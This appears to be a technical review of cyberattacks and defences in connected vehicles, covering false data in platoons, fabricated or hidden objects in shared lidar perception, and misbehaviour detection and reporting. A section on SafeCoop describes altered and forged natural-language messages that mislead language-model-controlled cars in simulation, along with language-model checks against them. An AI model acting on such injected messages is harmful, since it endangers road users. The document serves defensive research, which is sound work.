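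Every message receives four scores between 0 and 1. They rate how well the sender's speed matches the leader's, whether its reported position fits the measured distance, whether its acceleration fits its measured motion, and how abruptly that acceleration changes. The system combines them as

*t* = (speed)⁴ × (distance) × (acceleration)² × (abruptness).

A message with a speed score of 0.95, an acceleration score of 0.7 and perfect scores for the rest gets an overall score of 0.81 × 0.49 = 0.40. If an expected message does not arrive, the overall score is 0.

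The follower combines these ratings into a trust score *T*. With each new message, it multiplies the weight of the older ratings by 1 − 0.85*T*. For a fully trusted vehicle, only 15 percent of that weight remains, so a few false messages can ruin its score. At a score of 0.1, more than 90 percent remains, so bad ratings last and trust recovers slowly.

The gap depends on the trust score. Above 0.8, the follower keeps the normal platoon gap. Between 0.8 and 0.2, it widens the gap as trust falls. At 100 km/h, with a normal gap of 5 metres, a score of 0.5 gives a gap of 13.5 metres. Below 0.2, the follower stops using the other vehicle's data, switches to ACC and slowly increases the gap to 1.2 seconds, or 33 metres at 100 km/h. It also sends an extra message to warn the vehicles behind.

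Garlichs and colleagues repeated the false-data attacks from the 2017 study in their simulation. Their system prevented every crash, but its reaction was not always smooth. In one run at 150 km/h with a gap of 5 metres, the compromised vehicle falsely reported emergency braking. The follower braked at 7.5 m/s², the maximum in the simulator, and detected the contradiction only when the next message arrived.

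The vehicles farther back then briefly lowered their trust in the vehicles ahead. At first, the vehicle directly behind the victim could hardly distinguish an attack from the victim's defence. Trust recovered, but the platoon split in two, and the rear half remained rather unstable, though it did not crash. On a real road, a driver behind the platoon might not react to such sudden braking in time.

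### Limiting what received data can do

A follower can also limit the damage from false data before it detects anything. Lyons and colleagues divide the acceleration command into two parts, one from the car's own sensors and one from the received acceleration. They choose the settings of the first part so that the car can always stop in time. The radio part can improve the ride, but two rules restrict it:

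1. It may speed the car up only to a certain limit, which depends on the car's current speed.
2. If the car gets too close for its speed relative to the vehicle ahead, the radio part drops to zero and the sensor part brakes fully.

*Enhancing Vehicle Platooning Safety via Control Node Placement and Sizing* (2025) likewise limits the part of the command that depends on communication.

Lyons and colleagues simulated eleven vehicles travelling at 90 km/h with gaps of 6 metres. With attack detection switched off, all the followers received false accelerations for 100 seconds, and then the leader made an emergency stop. In 3,000 runs, there were no collisions, and no gap fell below 4 metres during the attacks. With a competing controller, vehicles also avoided collisions during the attacks but collided in the emergency stop. That controller limited the radio part of the command but did not account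 for both parts using the same brakes.

The calculation behind this result assumes that all vehicles have equally strong brakes and respond immediately. Real vehicles, especially loaded trucks, meet neither condition. The rules prevent a follower from accelerating into the vehicle ahead, but false data can still make the follower brake for no reason.

### Moving the suspect vehicle to the rear

In the same system, a follower also uses the received acceleration to predict how its speed relative to the vehicle ahead should change, and compares the prediction with its own measurements. If the difference stays too large for half a second, the follower stops using the received data and continues with ACC. The platoon then moves the suspect vehicle to the rear, where no member follows it, and the others can return to cooperative driving.

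Lyons and colleagues tested this with four small robots that drove at about one metre per second, half a metre apart. The leader sent false accelerations, and the robot behind it detected them within a few seconds. With no other traffic present, the three followers moved to a second lane, overtook the leader and returned to the first lane. The robots' sensors were too limited to measure relative speed, so the robots calculated it from speeds they received by radio. The test therefore did not show that the method works with independent sensor data, which its safety depends on.

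The method also assumes that the suspect vehicle sends false messages but drives normally. If an attacker controls its brakes or steering, the vehicle might not move to the rear.

Each vehicle reports which vehicles are directly ahead and behind, and the platoon uses these reports to plan the new order. Most false reports contradict those of two neighbours, so the majority can overrule them. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge one exception, in which the attacker can become the new leader. They consider this a minor threat because it can happen only once, but van der Heijden and colleagues regard the leader's position as complete control. Their limits on received data should still prevent a collision, though the attacker would set everyone's speed.

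### Estimating and removing the false part

Eslami and Yu try to correct false data so the platoon can keep using it. Each sender does an extra calculation on its own motion and broadcasts the result with its normal data. The receiver knows how this result changes over time. It uses any mismatch between the result and the data to estimate how much somebody has added to the data, then subtracts that amount. The remaining error depends on how quickly the false part changes, not on how large it is.

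They simulated a leader and seven followers at 72 km/h, with one attacked link between vehicles 3 and 4. The table gives the disturbance in each vehicle relative to that in vehicle 4, the first one affected:

| Vehicle | With compensation | Without compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.993 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.992 |

Three vehicles farther back, the disturbance had fallen to 0.24 of its original size with compensation and had hardly changed without it. Even without compensation, the disturbance shrank slightly at each step, which satisfies the condition for string stability. A string-stable platoon can therefore pass on a slow disturbance almost in full. Compensation also reduced the disturbance in vehicle 4, which the relative values do not show.

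In another test, false data affected all seven links. The smallest gap was 25.9 metres with compensation, compared with 3.6 or 13.3 metres without it, depending on the attack. Eslami and Yu also compared their method with one that discards the most unusual message and averages the rest. With every link attacked, that method had no honest messages to use, and the gap fell to 9.4 metres, compared with 25.8 metres under their own method.

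These results come only from simulation. In the model, messages are never delayed or lost, and all the vehicles change gear at the same moment. Followers also receive the position and speed of the vehicle ahead by radio, so the uncompensated platoon is probably more vulnerable than one that uses radar.

A bigger limitation is that the attack in this model alters data in transit from an honest sender, which signatures already guard against. A compromised vehicle is itself the sender and might not perform the extra calculation honestly, so the figure of 0.24 does not measure how well the method would work against such a vehicle.

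### Falling back to ordinary cruise control

If a follower no longer trusts the vehicle ahead, it can return to ACC. Van der Heijden and colleagues recommend doing this eventually even with the Ploeg controller, because the controller's estimate of the other vehicle's acceleration gets worse the longer it goes without messages. The follower can stop using the data immediately, but it is then too close for ACC and needs time to drop back.

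Suppose the platoon drives at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, with a time gap of 0.6 seconds, and ACC needs a time gap of 1.4 seconds. The distance then has to grow by about 22 metres, from 16.7 to 38.9. If the follower drives 2 metres per second slower than the vehicle ahead, this takes 11 seconds, plus a moment to slow down first. The follower covers almost 300 metres in that time.

Meanwhile, the car depends on its own radar and brakes. Barkai, Kreiss and colleagues (2026), in *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway*, calculate the gap it needs in case the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

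*g* ≥ *d* + max(0, (*v*² − *v*ₚ²)/(2*b*)),

where *d* is a small safety distance and *b* the maximum braking of both vehicles. A follower that is dropping back is slower than the vehicle ahead, so the last term is zero and even a short gap is enough. Barkai and colleagues developed the formula for small rail vehicles with identical brakes and motors that respond almost instantly.

On the road, the gap must allow for delays and unequal brakes. Suppose both vehicles start at 100 km/h, the follower takes half a second to detect the braking and respond, and it brakes at 7 metres per second squared while the vehicle ahead brakes at 8. The delay uses up 13.9 metres and the weaker brakes another 6.9, so the follower needs a gap of 20.8 metres to avoid a collision. The initial gap is 4 metres too short. Falling back at 2 metres per second, the follower adds the missing distance in about two seconds,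 or three if it slows down gently first. Most of the 11 seconds is therefore less dangerous than the beginning.

The car could shorten the dangerous period by braking harder at first, but the vehicles behind would then have to brake harder too. A supervising driver can do little during these seconds, because many people need a second or more to react. Radar-based automatic emergency braking is more realistic protection, and it has to stay active whatever the radio data indicates. If the gap is too short for the car to stop using radar alone, the platoon's safety depended on vehicles sending honest data even before the attack.

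Opening the gaps takes much longer if the whole platoon has to fall back. If each of seven followers needs 22 metres more, the last one has to drop back about 155 metres relative to the leader. This takes 78 seconds if no vehicle may drive more than 2 metres per second slower than the leader. It is quicker if only the follower directly behind the suspect vehicle switches to ACC and becomes the leader of a second platoon. Van der Heijden and colleagues would prefer all vehicles to agree on the change, to avoid a mixture of controllers, but agreeing takes time and depends on the same radio messages.

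A gap of 1.4 seconds may still be too short for string stability. It exceeds the one-second minimum in *Parasitic actuation delay limits the minimum employable time headway*, but van der Heijden and colleagues cite an analysis in which ACC was string stable at 2.2 seconds. The minimum depends on the vehicle and its controller. If the fallback gap is shorter than this minimum, each new braking disturbance will grow as it passes down the platoon, even though the false data no longer has any effect.

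## How one compromised vehicle corrupts shared perception

A platoon follower can check received data against its own radar, because the data describes the vehicle directly ahead. But shared perception is most useful for things the receiver's sensors cannot reach. On the motorway, a compromised truck could send the car behind it a picture that shows a nonexistent car or omits one that is braking, and the rear car would have no view of its own to compare with the picture.

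### What vehicles share and how a receiver combines it

Most research on shared perception uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. Vehicles can share their view at three stages of processing:

- Raw sensor data: the receiver merges the point clouds and then looks for objects in the result. This keeps the most detail but takes up the most radio capacity.
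- Learned features: a neural network in each vehicle turns the point cloud into a feature map, a grid of numbers that describes the surroundings from above. The receiver merges the maps and looks for objects in the merged map.
- Detected objects: each vehicle sends a finished list of objects with their positions and sizes, and the receiver merges the lists. This needs the least capacity.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes feature sharing as the dominant approach. However, the standard European and American messages for shared perception contain detected objects rather than features. Much of the research on attacks therefore concerns a kind of sharing that these messages do not support.

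Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-uniGuard*, set out how a receiver combines features:

1. Each vehicle *i* runs its sensor data *xᵢ* through an encoder *E*, which gives the feature map *fᵢ* = *E*(*xᵢ*).
2. The vehicles convert their maps to the receiver's coordinates, using their relative positions, and may compress them. This gives the messages *m*₁ to *mₙ*.
3. The receiver merges these messages with its own map: *z* = *A*(*f*₀, *m*₁, …, *mₙ*). The function *A* may take the largest value at each point, for example, or use weights that the network has learned.
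4. A decoder *D* turns the merged map into a list of objects, *y* = *D*(*z*).

The list *y* does not show which vehicle detected each object. Unless the car tracks this separately, its braking software treats an object that only an unverified vehicle detected the same way as one that its own lidar detected. People cannot spot false data in a feature map either, because the numbers have no obvious meaning.

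### Why one contribution can mislead every receiver

A false message in a platoon affects the following vehicles one after another. In shared perception, every vehicle in range merges the false message into its own model of its surroundings, so all of them can make the same mistake at once.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, measured how much false features can degrade object detection. They simulated five vehicles, two of them compromised, and used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how completely and correctly a system detects objects. With one common way of merging features, the score fell from 81 to between 11 and 17, depending on the attack, far below the 56 scored by a car that used only its own sensors.

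An attack on a single object hardly changes such a score but can be just as dangerous. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car turning left across oncoming traffic while an obstruction limited its view of an approaching vehicle. When false data kept the car from detecting that vehicle, the two collided.

Shared data is hardest to check where it helps most. The car turning left needed the data because its view was blocked, and the blocked view also kept it from noticing the error. Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider false objects in blind spots less dangerous, because blind spots tend to be some distance away. In their example from earlier work, the nearest error was more than 20 metres from the victim. A car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, so that margin is small.

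### Adding and hiding single objects

In a 2021 attack, false features caused errors throughout the receiving vehicle's perception. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack and found an average of 56 false detections per frame, many of them off the road or facing the wrong way. Such an attack is easy to notice. They then tested whether one compromised vehicle could instead add or hide a single chosen object.

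They used 300 simulated scenes for each goal, with three to five connected vehicles and a target less than 30 metres from the victim. The attacks succeeded this often:

| What the vehicles share | False object added | Real object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Learned features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Detected objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Average precision in the rest of the picture fell by less than 4 percent, so a car that monitored only its overall accuracy would have detected little change.

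When vehicles shared lists of detected objects, hiding an object almost never worked, because the object stays in the shared perception as long as one honest vehicle reports it. This protection fails if only the compromised vehicle can see the object, as with the truck on the motorway.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded eight scenes with three lidar-equipped cars at Mcity, a test track in Michigan built like a small town. They added the false data to the recordings and ran them through Apollo, Baidu's software for automated driving. In one scene, a car was turning right on a green light. With raw data sharing, a false vehicle appeared in 76 percent of the frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped the car. In another, a car was pulling out of a parking space, and the attack hid a vehicle approaching from behind for the first 45 frames. Apollo reported a collision.

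Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD) defends against false shared data by requiring each vehicle to send a second, simpler map of about 10 kilobytes, which marks every area as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver first looks for areas that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied. It then merges the maps and compares the result with the detected objects. An object in a free area may be false, and an occupied area without a detected object may contain a hidden one. The check takes 92 milliseconds.

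Zhang and colleagues report that CAD detected 91.5 percent of attacks in simulation, with a false positive rate of 3 percent. Their results for individual types of attack are lower, between 81 and 84 percent. False positives were more common for small objects, at about 14 percent for pedestrians and 6 percent for cyclists. In the test-track recordings, CAD detected the attacks at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking, which is enough time for an automated system to react but barely enough for many drivers.

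CAD works only if at least one honest vehicle can see the area in question. In the simulated scenes, the honest vehicles together could see 95.6 percent of the area within 30 metres of the victim. So few cars on the road today are equipped that often no other honest vehicle would be there to provide a second view.

### Small errors that build up

These attacks add or remove whole objects. Zhang, Zhang and Mao studied a smaller, longer-lasting error, in which a real vehicle appears up to half a metre from its true position in each frame. An error in a single frame is harmless and resembles ordinary sensor noise. But a car also tracks other vehicles from frame to frame and predicts where they will go. The tracked position was eventually off by about 1.4 metres, and the predicted path over the next two seconds was off by 3 to 5 metres on average. This prediction error is about the width of a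 lane, so a vehicle that stayed in its lane could appear to be cutting in.

A simulated car then reacted to these predictions. It braked without reason in 9 of 12 runs and lost 52 percent of its speed within a second on average. In another set of runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane but appeared to be out of the way. The car braked late in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h when it was 0.1 seconds from a collision.

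With only 12 runs, the true rate of needless braking could be anywhere from about 45 to 90 percent. The compromised vehicle was also the victim's only partner, so no honest third vehicle could contradict it. However, the false data changed the merged result even though the victim could detect the misplaced vehicle with its own lidar.

At a false positive rate of 5 percent, no earlier defence detected more than about 13 percent of these attacks. Most detected between 4 and 8 percent, hardly better than chance, since raising alarms at random 5 percent of the time would also catch 5 percent of attacks. CAD tolerates small differences between maps because maps from honest vehicles never match exactly. Methods that compare whole feature maps missed the attack because it changed less than 0.04 percent of the map.

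Zhang and colleagues therefore developed PoseGuard, which compares features only around objects close enough to affect the car's next manoeuvre. It detected 58 to 84 percent of the attacks on simulated data and all of those in the 22 driving runs. A weaker form of the attack succeeded in 42 to 68 percent of simulated cases, and PoseGuard detected it in only 9 to 15 percent.

A false positive rate of 5 percent would also be a problem in daily use. Lidar delivers about ten frames a second, so if the rate applied to each frame, a car would get a false alarm about every two seconds. Another option is to ignore received data wherever the car's own sensors are good enough. That could have prevented the needless braking, but Zhang and colleagues consider doing this without losing objects the car cannot see an open problem.

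### What each defence assumes

The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) argues that consistency checks between vehicles should be a core requirement for shared perception. These checks must compare a vehicle's contribution with a reference, and published methods use different references.

ROBOSAC, a method from 2023, merges data from random samples of vehicles and accepts a sample if the result agrees with the receiver's own view. It needs an estimate of how many vehicles are compromised. CP-uniGuard, the system by Hu and colleagues, does not. It splits the senders into two groups and tests each group against the receiver's own view. It then splits any group that fails until it has isolated the compromised vehicles. With *m* compromised vehicles among *n*, this takes at most

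2*m*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + (*n* − *m*)

tests, where the brackets mean rounding up. For two compromised vehicles among ten, the limit is 24, whereas testing every vehicle separately would take no more than ten. Splitting therefore saves work only when large groups pass at once. A more serious limit is that CP-uniGuard checks whether the objects the receiver detected itself are still there after merging. It cannot test an object that only other vehicles can see.

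Trust scores use evidence from many frames. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) introduced a method that raises a vehicle's score when its reports agree with the shared picture and lowers it when they do not. A simple score of this kind is

trust = *α*/(*α* + *β*),

where *α* counts the evidence for a vehicle and *β* the evidence against it. Suppose both start at 1, and in each of ten frames a vehicle reports 20 real objects correctly and one false one. Its score is then 201/212, or 0.95, although it has lied in every frame.

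SABER, the method by Liu and colleagues, addresses this by keeping a separate score for each combination of vehicle and object. In the example, the score for the false object would be 1/12, or 0.08. The lowest of these scores limits the vehicle's overall trust, so correct reports about other objects cannot make up for it. To avoid punishing occasional mistakes, SABER first keeps a running total,

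*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *ℓₜ*),

where *ℓₜ* is positive for an error about the object and negative for a correct report. It looks more closely only when the total passes a limit. It then compares the report with those of other vehicles and leaves out everything the suspect vehicle has contributed.

Methods such as LUCIA compare feature maps and give less weight to a vehicle whose map differs from the others. They work best when false data changes a large part of the map.

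Liu and colleagues tested four of these defences on simulated data. One compromised vehicle sent false features for ten frames, or about a second, to hide or add one object. The table gives the percentage of compromised and honest vehicles that each defence flagged:

| Defence | Hidden object: compromised | Hidden object: honest | False object: compromised | False object: honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
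| ROBOSAC | 3.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| LUCIA | 30.0 | 27.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| MATE | 94.7 | 26.0 | 34.3 | 20.7 |
| SABER | 85.9 | 1.3 | 87.6 | 1.4 |

ROBOSAC and LUCIA flagged compromised vehicles about as often as honest ones, so their warnings carried almost no information in this test. LUCIA did much better against an attack that changed the whole map, flagging 91 percent of compromised vehicles and 3 percent of honest ones. A defence that performs well against one attack may therefore be useless against another. SABER had the best balance between detecting compromised vehicles and not flagging honest ones, but its own developers ran the test. They also note that false reports lasting only one or two frames may end before SABER reacts.

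### When no vehicle counts as honest

All these methods treat the receiver as honest. Yu and colleagues, who published their method in March 2026, do not, because an attacker could also interfere with the receiver's sensors. Their method compares each frame with the one before it. If the two frames contain *D*₁ and *D*₂ objects and *M* of them match, the similarity is

*M*/(*D*₁ + *D*₂ − *M*).

Two frames with ten objects each, nine of which match, have a similarity of 9/11, or 0.82. Honest frames averaged about 0.8, while frames under attack rarely exceeded 0.3.

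When the similarity drops, the receiver splits the vehicles into two groups, merges the data of each group separately and compares both results with the last good frame. A group that contains a compromised vehicle should fail. If there are *k* compromised vehicles, a random group contains none of them with a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. The share of passed tests, *η*, therefore gives an estimate of their number:

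*k* ≈ log₂(1/*η*).

If a quarter of the tests pass, two vehicles are probably compromised. The suspects are the vehicles that never appear in a passing group.

In simulations with five vehicles, the method identified every compromised vehicle, even when four were compromised. It needed about four frames and wrongly flagged honest vehicles in only one of the settings, at a rate of 6 percent. After two compromised vehicles had reduced average precision to between 11 and 17, the method raised it to between 69 and 72, which is below the original 81 but above the 56 that a car achieves on its own.

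The method assumes the first frame is correct, so if a compromised vehicle is already sending false data when the receiver starts, those errors become the reference. It also slows down as groups grow, and with 20 vehicles it took up to 500 frames (about 50 seconds) to settle. It might also miss the slow shifts that Zhang, Zhang and Mao studied, because objects that move by half a metre still match those in the previous frame. Yu and colleagues did not test such an attack.

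### A compromised majority

The defences fail in different ways when most senders are compromised:

| Defence | What it compares reports with | With a compromised majority |
|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC, CP-uniGuard | The receiver's own view | Can still work for objects the receiver sees, but not for hidden ones |
| CAD | Maps from other vehicles and the receiver | Detects a conflict if one honest vehicle has a view, but a vote may blame that vehicle |
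| MATE, SABER | Reports from several vehicles | May lower the scores of honest vehicles |
| LUCIA | Features from other vehicles | May treat an honest map as the unusual one |
| The method by Yu and colleagues | The last good frame | Identified four compromised vehicles out of five in simulation |

The entries for MATE, SABER and LUCIA are inferred from how these methods work, because Liu and colleagues tested only one compromised vehicle at a time. Even when most vehicles are honest, SABER may be unable to decide between two conflicting reports if only one honest vehicle can see the object, because it has no reason to prefer either report. PoseGuard detected every attack in the driving runs, but the compromised vehicle was the victim's only partner in those runs, so they don't show how PoseGuard would handle several attackers working together.

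An attacker may not need many vehicles. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2023 that controlling every vehicle around a victim on a busy road would be too expensive to be realistic, but when few cars have the equipment, a receiver will often have just one partner, and that partner is the only source for anything the receiver cannot see. A single car could also outvote two honest ones by posing as several cars, which is called a Sybil attack.

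### Turning a defence against an honest vehicle

Consistency checks treat a vehicle that disagrees with the others as probably at fault. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the group that developed SABER, shows how an attacker could exploit this without compromising any vehicle. The attacker controls only a physical object on or beside the road. Most vehicles detect the object, but the victim, looking from another angle, often misses it. The victim then appears to be lying even though every vehicle is reporting honestly.

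In simulation, MATE's trust in the victim fell below its limit in up to 88 percent of scenes, compared with 13 percent without the attack. When the system excluded an honest vehicle in every frame, average precision fell by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on how the vehicles shared data. The loss under attack was smaller, at up to 6 points, because the defences did not always exclude the victim.

Liu and colleagues found that the defences most sensitive to an error about a single object were generally also the easiest to turn against an honest vehicle. Making a defence less sensitive would protect honest vehicles but let more real attacks through. They propose that each vehicle mark the areas where it is unsure of its own data, so that disagreements there don't count against any vehicle. This reduced the share of scenes in which MATE made errors from 88 to 29 percent. A compromised vehicle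 could presumably also claim to be unsure, so the rule may protect some false reports.

### Simulated and recorded data

Most of the figures so far come from simulated scenes. Two of the studies also used V2X-Real, a set of recordings from real vehicles and roadside sensors. The researchers added the effects of the attacks to the recordings afterwards, so nobody was at risk, but the recorded vehicles also couldn't react. The table compares results from the same fusion method on both kinds of data:

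| Result | Simulated scenes | Recorded road data |
|---|---|---|
| Small shifts bring another vehicle's predicted path within 3 metres of the victim | 19–50% | 7–11% |
| PoseGuard detects the small shifts | 80–84% | 49–53% |
| MATE distrusts an honest vehicle without an attack | 13% | 28% |
| MATE distrusts an honest vehicle because of the misleading object | 88% | 55% |

Both attacks were less effective on the recorded data. The small shifts had less effect partly because the vehicles were already farther apart. Without an attack, the closest predicted distance averaged about 7.1 metres in the recordings and 4.6 metres in the simulated scenes. The defences also did worse. PoseGuard missed about half the attacks, and MATE flagged more than a quarter of honest vehicles as untrustworthy when there was no attack, because real sensors and tracking produce more disagreement. These false alarms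 are a serious obstacle to using such defences on the road, where almost every vehicle is honest.

### Vehicles that exchange sentences

Some researchers want vehicles to describe in natural language what they detect and what they intend to do. A message might warn that a pedestrian ahead is about to cross but may hesitate, which a list of objects cannot express. Text also uses little radio capacity, and cars from different manufacturers can exchange it without sharing the same neural network. But a language model has to interpret the text, so a false message can influence the receiving vehicle's reasoning as well as its estimate of what is on the road.

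Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCoop*, tested this in 32 dangerous traffic situations in the driving simulator CARLA. Language models controlled four connected cars. The main measure was a driving score out of 100, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other errors:

| Condition | Driving score without defence | Driving score with defence |
|---|---|---|
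| No communication | 34.72 | – |
| Honest communication | 55.94 | – |
| Lost messages | 39.60 | – |
| Delayed or repeated messages | 42.30 | 46.26 |
| Altered content | 30.31 | 51.27 |
| Altered content and forged identities | 35.13 | 52.62 |

Altered content did the most damage, reducing the score from 55.94 to 30.31, lower than that of cars that did not communicate at all. Under the other attacks, communication was still slightly to moderately better than none. Forged identities did not make altered content more harmful, although they should have made the false messages look better supported.

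The defence, SafeCoop, uses language models to check each message in three ways. The first check looks for harmful or suspicious content, the second compares the message with the receiver's own camera images, and the third compares it with messages from other vehicles and the sender's earlier messages. Each check gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the receiver discards the sender's messages if the average is above 2.5. Under the worst attack, SafeCoop raised the driving score to 51.27, recovering 82 percent of the score lost to the attack. It helped much less against delayed or repeated messages, whose descriptions are plausible but out of date.

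The defence depends heavily on which language model it uses. When Gao and colleagues tested six models against attacks that combined altered content with forged identities, the F1 score for detecting the attackers ranged from 7 to 75 percent. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. All six were also too slow for real-time driving, taking 0.7 to 3.1 seconds per check when the researchers put the requirement at 0.02 to 0.5 seconds. This delay did not affect the simulated driving because the simulator paused until every model had answered. On a real road, a car at 50 km/h would travel 10 to 43 metres during the check.

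## How trust is withdrawn from a misbehaving vehicle

A car that discards messages from a vehicle it distrusts protects only itself, because other cars still accept the sender's valid certificates. For a compromised vehicle to be excluded everywhere, a car has to detect a false message, stop using the sender's data and report the misbehavior to an authority, which investigates and may revoke the sender's credentials.

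Suppose the front car in the motorway example is compromised and reports hard braking while driving at a steady speed. The truck behind it can detect with radar that the report is false, but the car behind the truck cannot.

### Checking messages on board

Misbehaviour detection means checking whether messages are physically plausible and consistent with other evidence. The European standard for reporting the results is ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026). It counts a false message as misbehaviour whether or not anyone intended it, and it groups the checks by what a car compares the message with:

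| Class | What the car compares the message with | Example of a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plausible limits for the values | A car reports a speed of 580 km/h |
| 2 | Earlier messages of the same type from the same sender | The position changes faster than the reported speed allows |
| 3 | Knowledge of the surroundings, such as a map | The reported position is not on a road |
| 4 | The car's own sensors | Radar shows that the vehicle ahead is not braking |
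| 5 | The sender's other types of message, or messages from other senders | Two cars report overlapping positions |

The truck can use a class 4 check. The rear car has to rely on a class 5 check, which works if the front car's status messages still show a steady speed. If those messages are also false, the rear car may have nothing to compare them with.

Many of these checks are simple arithmetic. A car that reports 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, should move 6 metres between two messages sent 0.2 seconds apart. If its reported position moves 40 metres, the check fails. Ordinary GPS errors can shift a position by several metres, so a strict limit would flag cars that aren't misbehaving. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's white paper *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021) describes a more tolerant version, which uses the margin of error that cars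 send with their data and gives a plausibility value between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail.

The car then combines the results. Under the simplest rule, it reports a sender after one failed check. Other rules add up the results of the last few messages, or ignore the sender for a time that depends on how serious the failure was. The white paper also reports results from SCA, a French research project that compared these fixed rules with machine learning in simulation. Some learned detectors were slightly better but took about 800 times as long to compute. According to the white paper, well-calibrated checks combined with temporarily ignoring the sender may therefore suit the first deployments better. SCA ended in 2020, and newer detectors may do better.

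ETSI also assumes that cars check their own messages before sending them. The Volkswagen that reported 580 km/h shows that this does not always work.

### Learned detectors and new attacks

Many learned detectors train on VeReMi, a public set of simulated safety messages in which the false ones are labeled. Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, removed some of the values because real cars lose data to radio gaps and sensor faults. Their detector learns from rewards and penalties, with a larger penalty for a missed attack than for a false alarm. With 20 percent of the values missing at random, its F1 score was 0.88 for senders that kept repeating one position and 0.86 for those that sent random ones. It did better than XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, but was very vulnerable to attackers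 who exploited the missing data.

*VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) is a more difficult dataset. It simulates traffic in Ingolstadt with cautious, normal and aggressive drivers, sensor errors and pseudonym changes. It contains 15 types of attack, six of them new. Detectors did worse on these attacks than on those in the earlier VeReMi Extension, so high scores on older data probably overstate how well a detector would work on the road.

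The training and test data come from different parts of the city, so a detector can't score well just by memorising local roads. But both sets contain all 15 types of attack, so a good score shows that a detector recognises familiar attacks in a new place and is little evidence that it would recognise unfamiliar ones. Researchers have to leave a type of attack out of the training data to test that.

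The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium warned that learned detectors might need retraining for each new type of attack. Anomaly detectors can reduce this problem because they learn what normal messages look like and flag anything that differs, so they don't need examples of every attack. *VehiGAN* combines several such models to make up for the weaknesses of each. However, anomaly detectors may also flag honest drivers who do something unusual, such as swerving around an obstacle.

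IRT SystemX's *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) describes a demonstration with Renault Ampere and two other companies, in which software detected malicious V2X data on a real car. A demonstration can show that the software runs on a car, but measuring how often it flags honest drivers would take many hours of ordinary traffic.

### Ignoring the sender

A truck can stop using messages from the car in front as soon as a check fails. ETSI does not regulate this reaction, so manufacturers can choose their own rules.

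*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes software that classifies every message before it reaches the driver assistance system. If the result is unclear, the software passes the message to a system outside the car that has more information, because dropping it could suppress a real warning. If the car has no connection, it quarantines the message and shares its observations with nearby vehicles. A hard-braking warning is useful for only a second or two, so passing it on or quarantining it may have the same effect as ignoring it.

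Ignoring the front car also stops working once it changes its pseudonym. A roadside unit can help without knowing who sent the false report. Shahariar and Phillips describe systems in which the unit collects information about an event and broadcasts a correction, which also reaches cars that arrive later.

### How often an alarm is right

When attackers are rare, most alarms concern honest vehicles, even if the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose one sender in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 91.5 percent of malicious senders and 3 percent of honest ones. The two detection rates are only illustrative. They come from CAD, the detector for shared perception, and describe attacks in simulated scenes, not senders on real roads.

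Among a million senders, the detector would flag 915 of the 1,000 malicious ones and 29,970 of the 999,000 honest ones. The share of correct alarms would be

915/(915 + 29,970) ≈ 0.03.

About 97 percent of the flagged vehicles would be honest. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 3 percent to about 0.09 percent.

Results on public datasets can hide this problem. In VeReMi NextGen, one vehicle in five is an attacker, and at that rate the same detector would be right in 88 percent of its alarms. The next table shows how the result changes if an authority acts only after several independent alarms about the same sender:

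| Malicious senders | Correct after one alarm | Correct after two | Correct after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 88% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 48% | 97% |

Requiring three alarms makes honest vehicles much less likely to be excluded, but only 77 percent of malicious senders would trigger all three. The alarms also have to be independent, and alarms from cars that use the same detector may not be.

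False alarms also add up over time. With a 3 percent false positive rate, an honest car that goes through 100 independent checks has a 95 percent chance of at least one false alarm. An authority that excluded every sender after one alarm would eventually exclude almost everyone. One alarm can justify ignoring a message or looking for more evidence, but it's a poor basis for revoking a vehicle's credentials.

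### Reporting to an authority

The truck has to report the front car to a misbehaviour authority to have it excluded everywhere. ETSI requires the report to include the original signed messages, the checks they failed and any other evidence those checks need. The authority can then repeat the checks, and the signatures prove that the messages came from the holder of the front car's key.

Radar evidence is weaker because it comes from the vehicle making the accusation. The authority can see that the front car reported hard braking, but it must rely on the truck's report that the car did not brake.

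The truck signs the report with its own pseudonym certificate and encrypts it. Under ETSI's rules, the authority must not be able to link either vehicle's pseudonym to its long-term identity. This protects both drivers' privacy but makes a Sybil attack with false reports harder to detect.

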